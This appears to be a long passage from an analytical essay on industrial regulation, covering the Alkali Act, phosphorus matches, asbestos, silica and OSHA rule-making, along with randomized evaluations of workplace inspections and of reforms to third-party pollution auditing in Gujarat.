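The 1969 Act also set a limit on coal dust, which causes black lung. In the early 1970s, the disease affected about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years. *A Scourge Returns*, an article on black lung in Appalachia, reports that rates then fell sharply until the 1990s, but that a doctor who read miners' X-rays believed he was seeing more severe cases again in the early 2000s.

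### The 95% rule

Britain had set a numeric limit on an industrial pollutant a century earlier. Alkali works used the Leblanc process to turn salt into soda for glass, soap and textiles. The process gave off hydrochloric acid gas, and by the 1850s the works were releasing about 115,000 tons of it a year. The gas killed crops and trees, but victims seldom won in court because they couldn't prove which works had done the damage.

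Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* recounts that William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer, invented a tower in 1836 that could condense almost all of the hydrogen chloride gas from alkali works. If his invention shows that the trade knew about the harm by 1836, regulation lagged by about 28 years, counting to the first inspections in March 1864. Parliament acted after large landowners, led by Lord Derby, complained about damage to their woods and to the value of their land.

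The Alkali Act of 1863 required every alkali works to condense at least 95% of its hydrogen chloride gas. Hawes (1995) found in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* that manufacturers had agreed to that figure with Lord Derby before the parliamentary inquiry began. They had another reason to cooperate: a county court had held in January 1863 that a farmer could recover all his losses from any one of the firms polluting his land. A higher court reversed that rule only after the Act had passed.

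Robert Angus Smith, a chemist, became the first inspector, with four sub-inspectors. His first report listed 64 works, or 16 for each sub-inspector. Each of the mill inspectors of 1833 had at least 750 mills.

Smith insisted on chemical analysis, partly because the results might have to be defended in court. A chemist could test for escaping acid by passing the gas through silver nitrate solution. One manufacturer in St Helens then passed the same gas over flowers under a glass shade. They stayed healthy for a fortnight but died within two hours when the condenser briefly worked less well.

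Turning a sample into a percentage took more work. Based on the national figures, a works that used 100 tons of salt a week would have produced about 58 tons of acid gas and could legally release about 2.9 tons. To check this, an inspector had to know how much salt the works had used, how much acid was in each cubic foot of chimney gas, and how many cubic feet went up the chimney. An Act of 1874 replaced the percentage with a limit of one-fifth of a grain of acid (0.013 grams) per cubic foot, which an inspector could check directly from a sample. However, a works could in principle meet this limit by diluting the gas with more air.

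A single sample also couldn't show what happened after the inspector left. Alfred Fletcher, one of the sub-inspectors, therefore built a self-acting device that drew samples from the flue over several days. The inspectors sealed it so that nobody at the works could interfere with it while they were away. This solved much of the problem that mill inspectors had faced with relays, where a single visit showed little about the rest of the day.

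Smith reported that every works was meeting the limit by February 1865, less than a year after inspections began. On average, they let 1.28% of the gas escape. Previously, 16% had been common and some works had released 40%. Derby told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that the weekly escape had fallen from 4,000 tons to 43, but the first figure was for liquid acid and the second for dry gas. By Smith's figures, the fall in dry gas was from about 1,000 tons to 43, or 96%. The 1,000 was Smith's estimate, and if 16% had been the average escape before the Act, the fall would be 92%. Either is a very large improvement, though all the measurements came from the inspectorate.

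### Why manufacturers complied

Compliance was cheap. The owner of one large works told Smith that he had been paying his neighbours £150 a year in damages and had spent £300 on the alterations, which paid for themselves in two years. Some works could also use the acid to make chlorine for bleaching powder, which paper-makers had begun to want for bleaching rags. In the formula for the expected penalty, such a firm's saving from breach was negative, so even a tiny fine would have been enough.

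Smith blamed ignorance for the firms' failure to condense the gas before the law required it. Few works employed a trained chemist, and owners who thought themselves blameless were surprised to learn that they were releasing several times the legal amount. Manufacturers as well as the state learned from the measurements, and with a numeric limit, manufacturers knew when they had done enough. The inspectors could also explain how to improve a condenser, which a retired army officer or a clergyman with the same legal powers couldn't have done.

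Britain's coal mine inspectors in 1851 were also experts who gave advice, but each had far more sites than a chemical works inspector and no numerical standard to enforce. The standard alone does not explain the difference in results, because ventilating a deep mine was harder than fitting a condensing tower, and coal owners had no by-product to sell.

### What the alkali law left out

Much of the acid that no longer went up the chimneys in St Helens went into the Sankey Brook. There it mixed with liquid from heaps of sulphurous alkali waste and gave off hydrogen sulphide, which people could smell up to eight miles away. The 1863 Act did not cover the brook, the heaps or the nearby copper smelters. It made the problem in the brook worse by forcing manufacturers to condense more acid.

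Later controls on this pollution were much vaguer. In 1873 the town council asked firms to stop dumping acid once they had found an arrangement that suited them, a request Hawes calls "a licence to do nothing". An Act of 1874 required firms to use the "best practicable means" against several other gases. Manufacturers promised in 1877 to keep acid out of the brook, but within about three years as much was going in as before. From 1881 it was an offence to let acid and alkali waste mix, but inspectors could rarely show whose waste was draining from heaps that were decades old.

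Hawes concludes that Smith's conciliatory methods couldn't get the manufacturers to act on hydrogen sulphide. Smith avoided prosecution where he could, and his inspectors acted partly as travelling consultants to the firms they policed. His published reports identified works by number, which protected trade secrets but made it hard for neighbours to learn who was polluting them. Some St Helens councillors were unhappy with Fletcher, who had done nothing about an escape of acid gas in 1880 and had implied that they should attend to other nuisances. When the council asked for an inspector to live in the town, Smith objected that it wanted someone to lie in wait for offenders, while he thought an inspector's job was to spread good methods.

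The charge that the inspectors were too friendly is only partly fair. The first two prosecutions under the 1863 Act were both against St Helens firms. By 1882 Smith was telling manufacturers that recovering the sulphur was urgent, and that the law must either compel them or give them more time. He died before he could follow this up. His superiors had sometimes overruled him, and he was asking for costly, unproven equipment during a slump that had bankrupted three of the town's oldest alkali firms. The same approach had worked in 1864, when the remedy was cheap and the limit was clear, so his manner can't fully explain the failure over hydrogen sulphide.

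The council got its resident inspector, Ballard, for a few years in the 1880s. He worked with the town's own nuisance inspectors, and in 1885 the medical officer reported that the only acid escapes noticed were accidental. This suggests that closer inspection helped, although the local industry was also shrinking. In 1890 only two manufacturers in the town were recovering sulphur from their waste. Hawes thinks the decline of the Leblanc process achieved much of what regulation had not. Tens of thousands of tons of old waste lay untouched until the twentieth century.

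## The record on slow diseases from phosphorus, asbestos and silica

When a boiler explosion killed people, the date and cause were clear, but phosphorus, asbestos and silica make people ill only after years of exposure. *Protecting the workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) puts this delay, called latency, at about 15 years for asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), 20 for lung cancer from asbestos and 30 or more for mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs).

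Diseases that take years to appear are hard for an inspector to find. If a tenth of a factory's workers leave each year, an inspector who visits 15 years after a group was hired, just as its members start to fall ill, will find only 21% of them still there. The sick probably leave sooner than the healthy, which makes the factory look even safer.

The table gives the five dates for each hazard. British factory inspectors already had powers of entry, so the fourth row gives the year they could first enforce a rule against the hazard.

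| Event | Phosphorus matches, Britain | Asbestos, Britain | Silica, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | 1845 | 1898 | 1700 |
| Official recognition | 1891 | 1930 | 1936 |
| First rule | 1891 | 1931 | 1971 |
| Inspectors able to enforce it | 1891 | 1932 | 1971 |
| First measured fall in harm | By 1911 | By 1955, but disputed | After 1968 |

The lag to the fourth row was 46 years for phosphorus matches and 34 for asbestos. From latency alone, we would expect a shorter lag for phosphorus, because the disease it caused was much easier to recognise. But a ban took 63 years for phosphorus matches and 101 for asbestos.

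### Phosphorus matches

Match-makers in Vienna began using white phosphorus in 1833, according to Stockman's *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers*. Some of the people who dipped and dried the matches developed "phossy jaw", which often began with toothache and a socket that wouldn't heal, and then parts of the jawbone died. Simon's *A Lecture on the Diseases of the Inferior Maxilla* credits Lorinser, a Viennese surgeon, with the first clear account, published in 1845 with cases going back to 1839. Five of Lorinser's nine patients died. *Phosphor-Necrosis*, an 1865 note in a medical journal, reported that matches could be made with the much safer red phosphorus and argued that there was no longer any reason not to ban the white kind.

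Britain tried to make the factories cleaner instead. From 1891 manufacturers had to report cases of the disease, and the Home Office added special rules for match works. The reporting rule failed at Bryant and May, the best-known British match company. In 1898 an inquest found that one of its workers, Cornelius Lean, had died of phosphorus poisoning. According to press reports reproduced in the National Archives' *The match girls strike*, inspectors then discovered 17 cases that the firm hadn't reported, and six of those workers had died. An inspector told the court that he and his colleagues had inspected the works constantly, and that the firm had assured them there were no cases.

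The firm knew about the phossy jaw cases because its own doctor had treated the victims and reported on them every week, according to *'Phossy Jaw.'*, a newspaper article of the time. Disclosing the cases would have brought a strict official inquiry, so the firm had a motive to hide them. The inspectors visited often but evidently never saw the doctor's reports, so better access to information would have helped them more than extra visits.

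Most of the offences were also too old to prosecute, because the law set a limit of six months. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) puts the fine and costs at £25 9s, or about £1 10s for each hidden case. In the same year, a foreman at Moreland's match works in Gloucester concealed a case, and the court imposed a fine of 10 shillings. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary then told Parliament that he knew of five more unreported cases there, and that the official list contained only the cases that firms had reported. The official figure of 36 cases among 3,134 phosphorus workers between 1894 and 1897 is therefore probably too low.

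### Why a substitute wasn't enough

Safety matches, which used red phosphorus, lit only on a prepared surface, and many customers wanted matches that would strike anywhere. Ministers feared that a British ban on white phosphorus would hand the export trade to foreign firms that still used it. This argument was weaker by 1898. Hansard records an MP pointing out that the French government was selling strike-anywhere matches marked "sans phosphore", and Bryant and May had said that it needed white phosphorus only for strike-anywhere matches.

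The new matches used phosphorus sesquisulphide, a compound that didn't cause the disease. *Annotations* (1910), a column in the journal *The Hospital*, put the extra cost of avoiding white phosphorus at no more than 5%. The saving that a firm would weigh against the expected penalty for using white phosphorus had therefore become small. But even 5% could matter to a firm if its competitors didn't pay it too.

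Countries that joined the Berne Convention of 1906 agreed to prohibit white phosphorus matches, so their manufacturers would all bear the same cost. Britain passed its ban in 1908. Finland had banned white phosphorus in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, according to the timeline in *Phossy Jaw*, so a cheap strike-anywhere substitute may not have been essential. But such a substitute probably made a ban much easier for countries with a large export trade.

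The ban was also easier to enforce than the rules on hygiene. A chemist could test a match bought in a shop, whereas an inspector checking the hygiene rules had to know whether workers washed their hands and whether the fans ran every day. Stockman thought that better ventilation and machinery had already made the disease much less frequent by 1899, but *Phosphorus Necrosis in Manufacture of Fireworks*, a US government bulletin, notes that cases kept appearing under even the strictest rules. In 1911 *The Hospital* described phossy jaw in England as "a pathological curiosity".

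In the United States, patents on the substitute caused part of the delay. The investigator J. B. Andrews found records of 40 cases at one of the best American factories, and three others had 82 between them. But the Diamond Match Company held the patents on the safe method, so a ban would have left its competitors dependent on it. *Annotations* (1911) reports that the company gave the patents to the public after a personal appeal from President Taft. In 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unsellable. It chose a tax because many lawyers doubted that Congress could ban their manufacture.

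### Asbestos before the regulations

In her report for 1898, the inspector Lucy Deane wrote that dust from asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, had "injurious" effects and that a microscope showed sharp, jagged particles. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, notes that asbestos was one of four dusty trades the women inspectors singled out that year. Their 1899 report gave it fewer than six lines in a volume of 536 pages. The inspectorate had appointed its first doctor, Thomas Legge, only in 1898 (*History of Occupational Safety and Health*), so he had to deal with every industrial disease in the country.

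The next warning came from a London doctor, Montague Murray. A patient of his who died of scarred lungs had told him that he was the only survivor of about ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now trying to keep the dust down. Latency makes this kind of reassurance common. Disease reflects the conditions of years before, so anyone can say that conditions have since improved, and it takes another fifteen years to find out whether they have.

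Factory inspectors looked into asbestos again in 1917, found no further evidence against it and didn't publish the results. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that American and Canadian companies began refusing to insure asbestos workers soon after 1918. An insurer loses money if it charges too little to cover workers who are dying, so it has a reason to act on weaker evidence than a government would require.

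In 1924 Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, died of scarred lungs. The pathologist William Cooke found mineral particles in her lungs and published the case. After a Glasgow doctor reported another sick asbestos worker in February 1928, the inspectorate asked one of its doctors, Edward Merewether, to investigate. He examined 363 people who worked with almost pure asbestos dust. About a third of those with more than five years in the industry had asbestosis, as did four-fifths of those with more than 20 years, according to Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018). He could examine only people still at work, so the true proportions were probably higher.

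Merewether and the engineer Charles Price concluded, in a report that went to Parliament in March 1930, that years of breathing asbestos dust caused a disease that could disable and kill (Merewether and Price, 1930). But Merewether was optimistic about prevention. Spinners seemed to have little asbestosis, so he thought that reducing the dust elsewhere to below the level in the spinning rooms would prevent the disease from developing fully within a working life.

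A committee of two inspectors and three company representatives turned this into a "dust datum", which required special dust controls only for processes dustier than flyer spinning, a common kind of spinning. The choice looks unwise, since Kershaw had worked in a spinning room, though perhaps in worse conditions. The datum was also much harder to check than the 95% limit for alkali works, because it set no number and relied on comparing one dusty room with another.

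The Asbestos Industry Regulations took effect on 1 March 1932. They required exhaust ventilation or breathing apparatus in the dustiest processes, but didn't cover ship-board work or people who handled asbestos only occasionally.

### Enforcement after 1931

The 1931 rules led to few recorded prosecutions. A minister told Parliament in 1974 that two firms had faced four charges under the rules between 1964 and 1970, with fines of £220, and that no records of earlier cases were available (Hansard (1974)). There may therefore have been earlier prosecutions. Regulatory lag would be at least 66 years instead of 34 if it were measured to the first recorded prosecution.

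New and wider regulations came into force in May 1970. Hansard (1976) records 120 successful prosecutions under them by the end of 1975, with £7,800 in fines. The average fine had risen only from £55 a charge to £65, less than prices had risen, so almost all of the change was in how often inspectors prosecuted. Inspectors had become much more willing to go to court, since the wider coverage of the new rules can hardly explain an increase from four charges to 120 in periods of about the same length.

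It is harder to tell whether the 1931 rules worked. In November 1934 the Home Secretary said that the department knew of about 60 deaths and that its senior doctor attributed all of them to exposure before the rules (Hansard (1934)). The doctor's explanation was almost certain to be true whether or not the rules worked, because they were less than three years old and the disease usually took far longer to kill.

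Bartrip reports that recorded asbestosis deaths doubled between 1931 and 1957, to 18, while the amount of asbestos that Britain imported and kept rose more than sevenfold. Deaths per ton therefore fell by over 70%. But most of those who died in 1957 had probably first breathed the dust before the mid-1940s, so the 1957 tonnage is a poor measure of their exposure. Richard Doll's 1955 study of lung cancer in asbestos workers provides better evidence. It found that both asbestosis and the cancers associated with it were less common among workers with fewer years of exposure before 1933. The rules probably did reduce disease in the factories they covered, though not to a safe level.

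### Whether the inspectorate failed

The historian Geoffrey Tweedale, the physician Morris Greenberg and the lawyer Nick Wikeley have all harshly criticized Britain's regulation of asbestos. Greenberg asked why the first regulations took so long after Deane's warning. Wikeley, who called the 1931 regulations "a licence to kill", argued that officials and manufacturers had settled them before the unions had any real say. Tweedale extended the criticism to the decades after 1931 in his history of Turner & Newall, which owned Turner Brothers.

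Bartrip thinks these critics judge the past by what doctors learned later. The asbestos industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921, asbestosis looked like tuberculosis, and sick workers left the industry. Leading textbooks on industrial disease didn't discuss asbestosis. After Cooke and others had produced good evidence, the inspectorate opened an inquiry, and regulations were in force four years later. Bartrip also notes that nobody involved at the time accused the inspectorate of delay.

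Bartrip's account of the negotiations is fairly persuasive. The Home Office met the manufacturers for nine months before it sent anything to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), but it then accepted some of the unions' points, and neither side changed much. The TUC's medical adviser, Legge, had resigned from the inspectorate because the government wouldn't ban lead paint, so he was unlikely to favour the industry. He praised the regulations and hoped they would almost eliminate the disease.

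The critics have a good reply about the years before 1928. Legge himself wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention" had been "badly missed", words that Gee and Greenberg quote at the head of their account in *Asbestos*. When Merewether finally examined the workers, he found disease in a large share of them, and a similar survey in 1917 might well have found the same. The inspectorate was therefore ignorant partly because it had not looked, as with BSE. The lack of complaints is only weak evidence in the inspectorate's favour, since the people with most to complain about were dead or thought they had tuberculosis. Greenberg (2008), in *Selikoff, asbestos and "la trahison des clercs"*, calls the accusation of hindsight a "facile ploy" that the industry's allies used for years.

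Bartrip replied to his critics in the same journal. In *Rejoinder*, he concedes that the 1931 rules didn't go far enough and that official figures probably missed some deaths, but says officials couldn't have known either at the time. He also discloses that Turner & Newall had supported his work and opened its archive to him. That is a reason to check his selection of documents, though the union letters he quotes are real evidence.

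The inspectorate's record after 1932 is harder to defend. Tweedale and Hansen report that by the 1940s some doctors and the leading firms had noticed an unusual number of lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers. Doll confirmed the link in 1955, but the government did not replace the regulations until 1969. Officials had expected low-dust factories to be safe, and they had little reason to test that belief as long as they trusted the companies and saw few deaths.

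Many victims had never worked in an asbestos factory. Gee and Greenberg describe a hospital surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital. Britain banned white asbestos, the last type in common use, in 1999. Annual imports had already fallen from 190,000 tonnes in 1973 to 1,840 in 1998. Almost no industry was left to oppose the ban, which fits Collingridge's idea that dependence on a technology makes it hard to control.

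### Silica and the time it takes to write a rule

Silica is the main mineral in sand and many kinds of rock. Cutting or blasting it produces a fine dust that scars the lungs, a disease called silicosis. The Italian physician Bernardino Ramazzini described lung disease in stonecutters in 1700. The American government's delay is better measured from 1936, when the US Labor Department held a national conference on silicosis after hundreds of men had died from drilling a tunnel at Hawks Nest in West Virginia. Most American workplaces had no federal silica limit until 1971, 35 years later.

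OSHA could set that limit quickly because Congress had let it adopt existing standards in its first two years without the usual procedures. Most of these standards have never changed. In 1974 government researchers recommended a silica limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, about half of what OSHA allowed in general industry. OSHA announced that it was considering a new rule but didn't finish one. It started again in 1997, published a proposal in 2013 and issued the final rule, with the 50-microgram limit, in March 2016. Enforcement began in construction in September 2017 and in most other industries in 2018. The rule took 19 years from the second attempt and 41 from the first.

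Silicosis deaths had been falling since at least 1968, when national counts began, from over 1,000 a year to under 200 by the early 2000s. The decline started before OSHA existed and was largely over before the 2016 rule, so neither OSHA nor the rule can explain all of it. Employment in foundries and other dusty trades also shrank.

Silica was an extreme case of a general problem. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months to complete. The shortest took 15 months and the longest about 19 years. Sixteen took more than ten years, according to GAO's dates.

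| Standards completed | Number | Average months from start to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 |
| All, 1981–2010 | 58 | 93 |

The average understates the delay because it leaves out standards that OSHA hadn't finished, including the one for silica. The fastest standard, a 1989 update of exposure limits that took 15 months, is also misleading because a court later struck it down.

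Officials and experts told GAO that the delays came mainly from procedures Congress and presidents had added since 1980, changes in OSHA's priorities, and courts that demanded more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. OSHA must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every affected industry. To do this, its staff visit worksites, but they generally don't use their inspection powers, so they see only the firms that let them in. A survey of employers takes at least a year to design and get approved. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, OSHA takes 50% longer to set a standard than the Environmental Protection Agency.

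Latency doesn't seem to slow a standard once an agency has started work on it. Health standards took an average of six years and four months, compared with eight and a half years for safety standards, although several experts had told GAO that health standards were harder to issue. Part of the reason is that Congress or a court had set a timetable for 6 of the 23 health standards but only 3 of the 35 safety standards. Even if all nine took the average time for standards with a set timetable, the other health standards would still have been about two years faster than the other safety standards. Latency probably causes most of its delay before an agency decides to start.

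Disasters don't reliably speed up rule-making either. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, federal investigators urged OSHA to write a rule on explosive dust. Two years later, a sugar refinery in Georgia exploded and killed 14 people. Nearly six years after the investigators' recommendation, OSHA still had not issued a rule.

Deadlines look more promising as a way to speed up standards. The nine standards with a timetable from Congress or a court took an average of 55 months, while the other 49 took about 100. This comparison may overstate the effect of deadlines, because Congress excused at least three of the nine from some procedures and may have chosen hazards that people already agreed on.

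Even a finished rule can be delayed before inspectors enforce it. MSHA adopted the 50-microgram silica limit for mines in 2024, eight years after OSHA did. In April 2025, days before coal mines had to comply, a federal appeals court put the rule on hold.

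## Experiments on whether inspection works

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms tends to make inspection look harmful, because inspectors go where accidents happen. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) reports that in fiscal year 2015 federal OSHA made 19,293 inspections prompted by deaths, complaints, referrals and the like, and 16,527 that it had planned itself. The planned inspections also went mainly to dangerous workplaces.

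This selection bias can also make inspection look better than it is. Inspectors visit firms after an unusually bad year, which is usually followed by a better one even without a visit. From 1999 OSHA put worksites with very high injury rates on a list for inspection. Four years after the year that put them on the list, their average rate had halved, from 19.1 serious cases per 100 full-time workers to 9.5. OSHA had made planned inspections at only 30% of these sites. If each inspection prevented 1.8 cases per 100 workers, Li and Singleton's main estimate, inspections would explain only about 0.5 of the 9.6-case fall. Most of the rest is probably regression to the mean, since a terrible year is partly bad luck, which seldom lasts.

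Inspections also change how employers record injuries. OSHA requires employers to keep injury logs, and its officers often find gaps and demand more complete logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even though the work is no more dangerous. Levine told a House subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) that after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

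If firms are chosen for inspection at random, the inspected firms should be, on average, no more dangerous or unlucky than the others. But inspections may still affect what firms record in their injury logs, so researchers also need a count of injuries that inspectors don't influence.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006 California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the journal article behind the testimony, compared 409 of them with 409 eligible workplaces the agency hadn't picked. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Each control was matched to a selected workplace in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in size. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs.

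Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, assuming the published figures use a logarithmic scale, as they appear to. The improvement lasted at least five years. Costs fell more than the number of injuries, so the average claim must have become about 18% cheaper. Inspections may have prevented severe injuries in particular, or the controls may have had a few very expensive accidents by chance.

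The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Employment was 2.7% higher at the inspected firms, with an interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since the interval runs from −8.4% to 8.8%.

The study falls a little short of the clinical trial to which Levine compared it. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for grading research, points out in its review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, that the researchers had to build a control group by matching because they didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected firm, so the controls may include firms they had skipped. If they skipped firms that seemed safe, the difference between the two groups wasn't due to chance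 alone. CLEAR rated the evidence "moderate", though it was reassured by the similar injury trends in both groups before the inspections.

Levine also estimated, very roughly, that one inspection saved society $230,000 over five years. This assumes that every cost of injury fell by 26%, as compensation costs did. If those costs fell by only 9.4%, as injuries did, the saving would be about $86,000. Even that is far more than the roughly $6,500 an average federal inspection cost OSHA in 2016, but neither savings estimate subtracts what employers spent on repairs.

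### OSHA's cutoff and its lottery

Li and Singleton used OSHA's inspection list as a different kind of experiment. OSHA ranked sites by their rate of injuries and illnesses serious enough to keep a worker off the job or move the worker to lighter or different duties. Sites above a cutoff, often 14 such cases per 100 full-time workers, went on the primary list. A site with a rate of 14.1 is much like one with a rate of 13.9, but among about 62,000 sites, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points.

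Li and Singleton estimated the effect of one inspection by dividing the drop in injuries at the cutoff, about 0.41 serious cases per 100 workers, by the jump in inspections, 0.227. The result was 1.8 fewer serious cases per 100 workers, a reduction of about 20%. They found no such drop in states that didn't use the list, which makes it unlikely that something else changed at the same point. But matching records by name and address missed about 17% of inspections, so the true reduction could be nearer 1.5 cases per 100 workers.

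The benefit appeared only in the first calendar year after the inspection period. Li and Singleton also found no significant effect on the total number of injuries or on injuries that kept workers at home. Because only the rate that OSHA used for its list fell, managers may have learned to relabel injuries. Li and Singleton reply that employers reported their rates before OSHA set the cutoff. When inspectors returned within a year, they cited only about 0.3% of sites for record-keeping violations, both above and below the cutoff. Another possible explanation is that accidents became milder, so that workers who would once have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle this.

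OSHA couldn't inspect every site on its lists, so many of its offices chose among them by lottery. This gave Levine, Toffel and Johnson a truly random control group, which they had lacked in California. Their project summary, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, put the cost of the study at about $153,000. This was low for a national trial because OSHA and others already collected the data.

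The final sample was 13,251 sites. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that injuries involving days away from work fell by 3% at the sites OSHA had randomly selected for inspection, over the year of selection and the next three years. OSHA inspected about 80% of those sites, which implies a 4% reduction at the sites it inspected. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

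*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later used the same lottery to estimate a 9% reduction in serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. This is higher than the 3% estimate partly because OSHA also inspected 24% of the undrawn sites within three years, which made the two groups more alike. But dividing the 3% by the remaining 56-percentage-point gap in inspection rates gives only about 5%, so the longer period and other choices in the analysis probably matter too. The 3% figure deserves more weight because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

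| Study | Measure of injuries | Estimated effect of an inspection | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, matched controls | Compensation claims | −9.4% | Up to five years |
| Federal cutoff | Cases causing absence or changed duties | −20% | First year after the inspection period |
| Federal lottery, planned analysis | Injuries causing absence | −4% | Four years |
| Federal lottery, later analysis | Serious injuries | −9% | Five years |

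The studies measured different things at different workplaces. The Californian firms had 34 employees on average and were in dangerous industries, though any one of them might have been fairly safe. The cutoff study covers larger sites whose own injury rates were worse than about 85% of those surveyed, so it provides no evidence about firms like the Californian ones. Its sites probably had more hazards for an inspector to find. If the effect of a visit fades, a first-year estimate will also exceed an average over several years, although the gains in California didn't seem to fade. Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. A true reduction of 4% to 8% would fit both the Californian study and the lottery, and the 20% figure is probably too high for a typical inspection.

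### Warnings without a visit

OSHA sent thousands of letters, which cost much less than inspections, to employers with high injury rates. The letters encouraged employers to consider hiring a safety consultant, talking to their insurer or asking OSHA's own consultation service for help (Juras, Honnef and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)*).

*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial that randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to a letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. Sites assigned a letter went on to have 6.46 serious cases per 100 workers, compared with 6.52 at their controls. A letter and an inspection together reduced the rate by about 7%, but the true effect could have been anything from a 25% fall to a 10% rise.

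The Labor Department's website mistakenly listed most of this trial's control sites as having received letters. The government cancelled the survey that was meant to supply later injury rates, and OSHA left 215 control sites off its schedule of follow-up visits. In the part of the trial that tested inspections, later injury rates were missing for 71% of the control sites and 47% of the treated sites. The trial could reliably have detected only a fall of about 21% or more, so its failure to find an effect is only weak evidence against the Californian result.

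Li and Singleton provide better evidence on the letters because employers received one only if they were above a lower cutoff. Injury rates were 0.2 cases per 100 workers higher just above that cutoff than just below it, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.04. The letters evidently did little to reduce injuries among employers near the cutoff.

Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, used a small trial by Norway's environmental agency to separate the effect of announcing inspections from the effect of the inspections themselves. Firms told to expect more frequent audits complied no better than before, while firms that the agency audited complied substantially better afterwards. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect from the announcement, but managers may also discount a warning until an inspector arrives.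 This is a problem for the theory that a credible threat of inspection can replace most visits.

Evidence from Norway also gives reason to doubt that firms obey rules as widely as Harrington's puzzle suggests. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found few inspections, fines or serious violations there. But minor violations, against which enforcement was lax, were common, so much of the apparent compliance disappears when they are counted.

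### Who picks and pays the auditor

Telle also found that the agency's on-site audits detected more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves. Many governments try to solve this underreporting by requiring a third-party auditor. But a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, as American steamboat owners did with their inspectors after 1838.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's courts had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

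These safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit.

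The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the researchers judged subject to the audit rule. For a random half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
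- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut this to about 5%. Many audit firms worked for plants in both halves of the experiment, and they reported more honestly where the new terms applied. False reporting therefore depended on the terms auditors worked under, not just on who became an auditor. Anyone auditing an AI company that can replace them would face a similar temptation.

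The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

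Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The timing suggests that paying for accuracy mattered, since reported pollution at the plants with reformed audits jumped when the bonus began. A higher fee would probably have done little by itself, because auditors could have taken the money and continued to invent readings, while random assignment alone would have left them underpaid and unchecked. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually have colluded with them.

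The reform looks cheap relative to its benefits, which Duflo and colleagues put at $7,300 a plant against a cost of about $1,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive" and count only the cost of the plants' new equipment, not of running it.

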